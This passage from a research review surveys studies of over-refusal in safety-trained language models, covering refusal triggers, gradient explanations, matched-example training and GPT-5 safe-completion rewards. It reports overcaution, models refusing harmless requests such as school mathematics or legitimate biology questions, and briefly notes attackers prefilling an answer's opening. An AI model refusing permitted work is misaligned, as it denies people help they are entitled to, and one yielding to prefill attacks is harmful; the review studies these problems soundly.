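Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. The model refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts before training and 71.4% after. After training, it also refused 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details.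 The harmless parts of a harmful prompt, such as "filing cabinet" or "can you help me", had become triggers for refusal.

The same study allows a rough test of whether penalizing harmful responses makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Xue and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and a rule rewards or punishes each as a whole. With the same ordinary instructions mixed in, this model refused 67% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, compared with 96% for the model trained on fixed refusals. On a set of everyday conversations the rates were 6.7% and 57.2%, and on the hard subset of OR-Bench both were above 98%. Training on fixed refusals, which never penalizes a harmful response, therefore led to about as much over-refusal or more. The comparison isn't exact, because the model trained on fixed refusals was also slightly safer.

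Lu and colleagues studied how training on one prompt changes a model's response to another. When a model learns to refuse one prompt, its probability of refusing another rises roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' effects on the model's parameters are. This similarity was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound like them, and it barely changed during safety training, so refusals of both kinds rose together.

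Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage before safety training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. Its contrastive loss compares only prompts. With Llama 3 8B, compliance on OR-Bench rose from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. With Qwen2.5 7B, compliance rose from 34% to 71% and safety fell from 95% to 94%. The models lost a little general ability, and a judge preferred their answers slightly less often. Over-refusal fell sharply even though the added stage used no responses, which is hard to explain if suppressed response text is the main cause.

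Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe the effect in terms of gradients. For a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, let *g*<sub>refuse</sub> and *g*<sub>help</sub> be the loss gradients for refusing it and for helping, and let *g*<sub>harm</sub> be the average gradient from the harmful prompts in training. One training step of size η on the harmful prompts then changes the model's preference for refusing the harmless one by about

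$$\Delta\big[\log p(\text{refuse}) - \log p(\text{help})\big] \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{harm}}\rangle$$

The preference rises if *g*<sub>harm</sub> points more in the direction of refusing than of helping. Chen and colleagues found that it does in Llama 2 7B. Gradients from harmful prompts were also very similar to one another, partly because refusals are repetitive. These gradients therefore accumulate along a few directions, while those from ordinary prompts are more varied. Their method, GOAL, removes those directions from the updates for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and adds a contrastive loss.

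In this account, even correct training examples can't fully prevent over-refusal, because other examples in the same data push the model toward refusing. Locating harm in rejected responses wouldn't remove that effect. But the evidence for this account comes only from 2023 and 2024 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Current models reason about a request before answering, which could make their refusals depend less on its surface wording.

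### Sparing harmless text and staying safe

Penalized responses in DPO or reinforcement learning could still contribute to refusals of harmless requests. Localization can remove that contribution only if its scores spare the right text, which they may not always do. Zhao and colleagues' token weights emphasized words like "cannot" when the safe reply followed the start of a harmful one, but otherwise fell mostly on unimportant words. The weights came from a DPO-trained model, as they do in other token-weighting methods.

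A weak localizer may still keep a model safe. Rathi and Radford found that a poor token classifier can remove the target knowledge well if the developer lowers its threshold. But a lower threshold also removes more harmless text, which localization is supposed to avoid.

The parts that would help the student most are also the riskiest to leave unpenalized. If training doesn't penalize the friendly greeting, the model may keep greeting dangerous requests warmly, and it then has to stop before giving the dangerous instruction. Attackers exploit this weakness by writing the start of the answer themselves. Li and colleagues used their monitor in a token-weighted DPO experiment, and harmlessness went up. This is direct evidence that a model can stay safe under a localized penalty, but the experiment was very small and didn't measure refusals.

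The evidence on safety from pretraining is more encouraging. Rathi and Radford tested how easily an attacker could restore the medical knowledge by training the model further. This took about 13 times as much text after token replacement as after RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after RMU. Replacing only the located tokens was thus more secure than removing whole documents. A penalty may not be as secure, since it leaves the knowledge in the model.

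### Remedies that need no localization

If over-refusal comes mostly from prompts, the obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues used their 248 rewritten prompts for this and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives results for the uncensored Llama 3 after training on fixed refusals:

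| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: everyday conversations | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals: OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusals: school mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training on the matched examples gave far better results on harmless requests and slightly worse results on harmful ones. The size of the advantage is doubtful, because the baseline refused nearly all school mathematics, which a model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't do. Lu and colleagues mixed 20,000 Alpaca examples with 1,000 refusals and found much less over-refusal, so the baseline here may have been unusually bad.

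Other results confirm that matched examples help when there are enough of them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 500 examples, including 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and were paired with helpful answers. Compliance on OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 20% to 59% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 73% with GOAL. On OKTest, which supplied no training prompts, compliance rose from 72% to 94% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 97% with GOAL. Most of the improvement therefore came from the examples. Safety stayed about the same.

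Lu and colleagues made a similar addition, but it helped little, and Llama 3 8B's result on OR-Bench did not change. However, their 250 look-alikes made up only about 1% of the training data, while Chen and colleagues used 20%. Chen and colleagues also retrained Lu and colleagues' contrastive method on the Chen data, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning on over-refusal in only 7 of 15 comparisons. A developer should probably try a larger share of matched examples before adopting a more complicated method.

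Training on harmless examples also seems to make reasoning models refuse fewer harmless requests. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that mixing in 100 harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal, while attacks succeeded only 4.0% to 7.3% of the time. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same idea in reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for concluding in its reasoning that a harmless request resembling a harmful one is harmless, and for then giving an answer that agrees with that reasoning.

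*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead changed the reward used to train GPT-5. Earlier training rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The new reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is the helpfulness of the whole response and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can count as helpful if it offers safe alternatives or explains a refusal well.

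Some invented scores for the six-sentence example show how this works:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sentences | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Everything except the dangerous instruction | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Training can teach the model to leave out the instruction in the fourth sentence even though the reward never identifies that sentence. The model tries several responses, and the one without the instruction scores best. A bare refusal scores lower than a useful partial answer, whereas a reward for safety alone would score them equally.

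Yuan and colleagues tested this with two models that differed only in their safety training. People compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts on illicit topics. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automatic grader rated the two models equally safe, and the new model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

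The gains were small on clearly harmless prompts and largest on malicious ones, where the new model replaced bare refusals with warnings and alternatives. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of better handling of doubtful requests than of fewer refusals of harmless ones. It also changed the examples the model imitates before reinforcement learning, so the reward may explain only part of the gains.

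GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the legitimate biology requests in *RefusalBench*, which suggests that safe completions haven't solved the problem of refusing harmless requests in the most sensitive subjects. OpenAI may have applied stricter rules or separate filters to biology by then, and a better reward can't prevent refusals of legitimate questions that the rules forbid.
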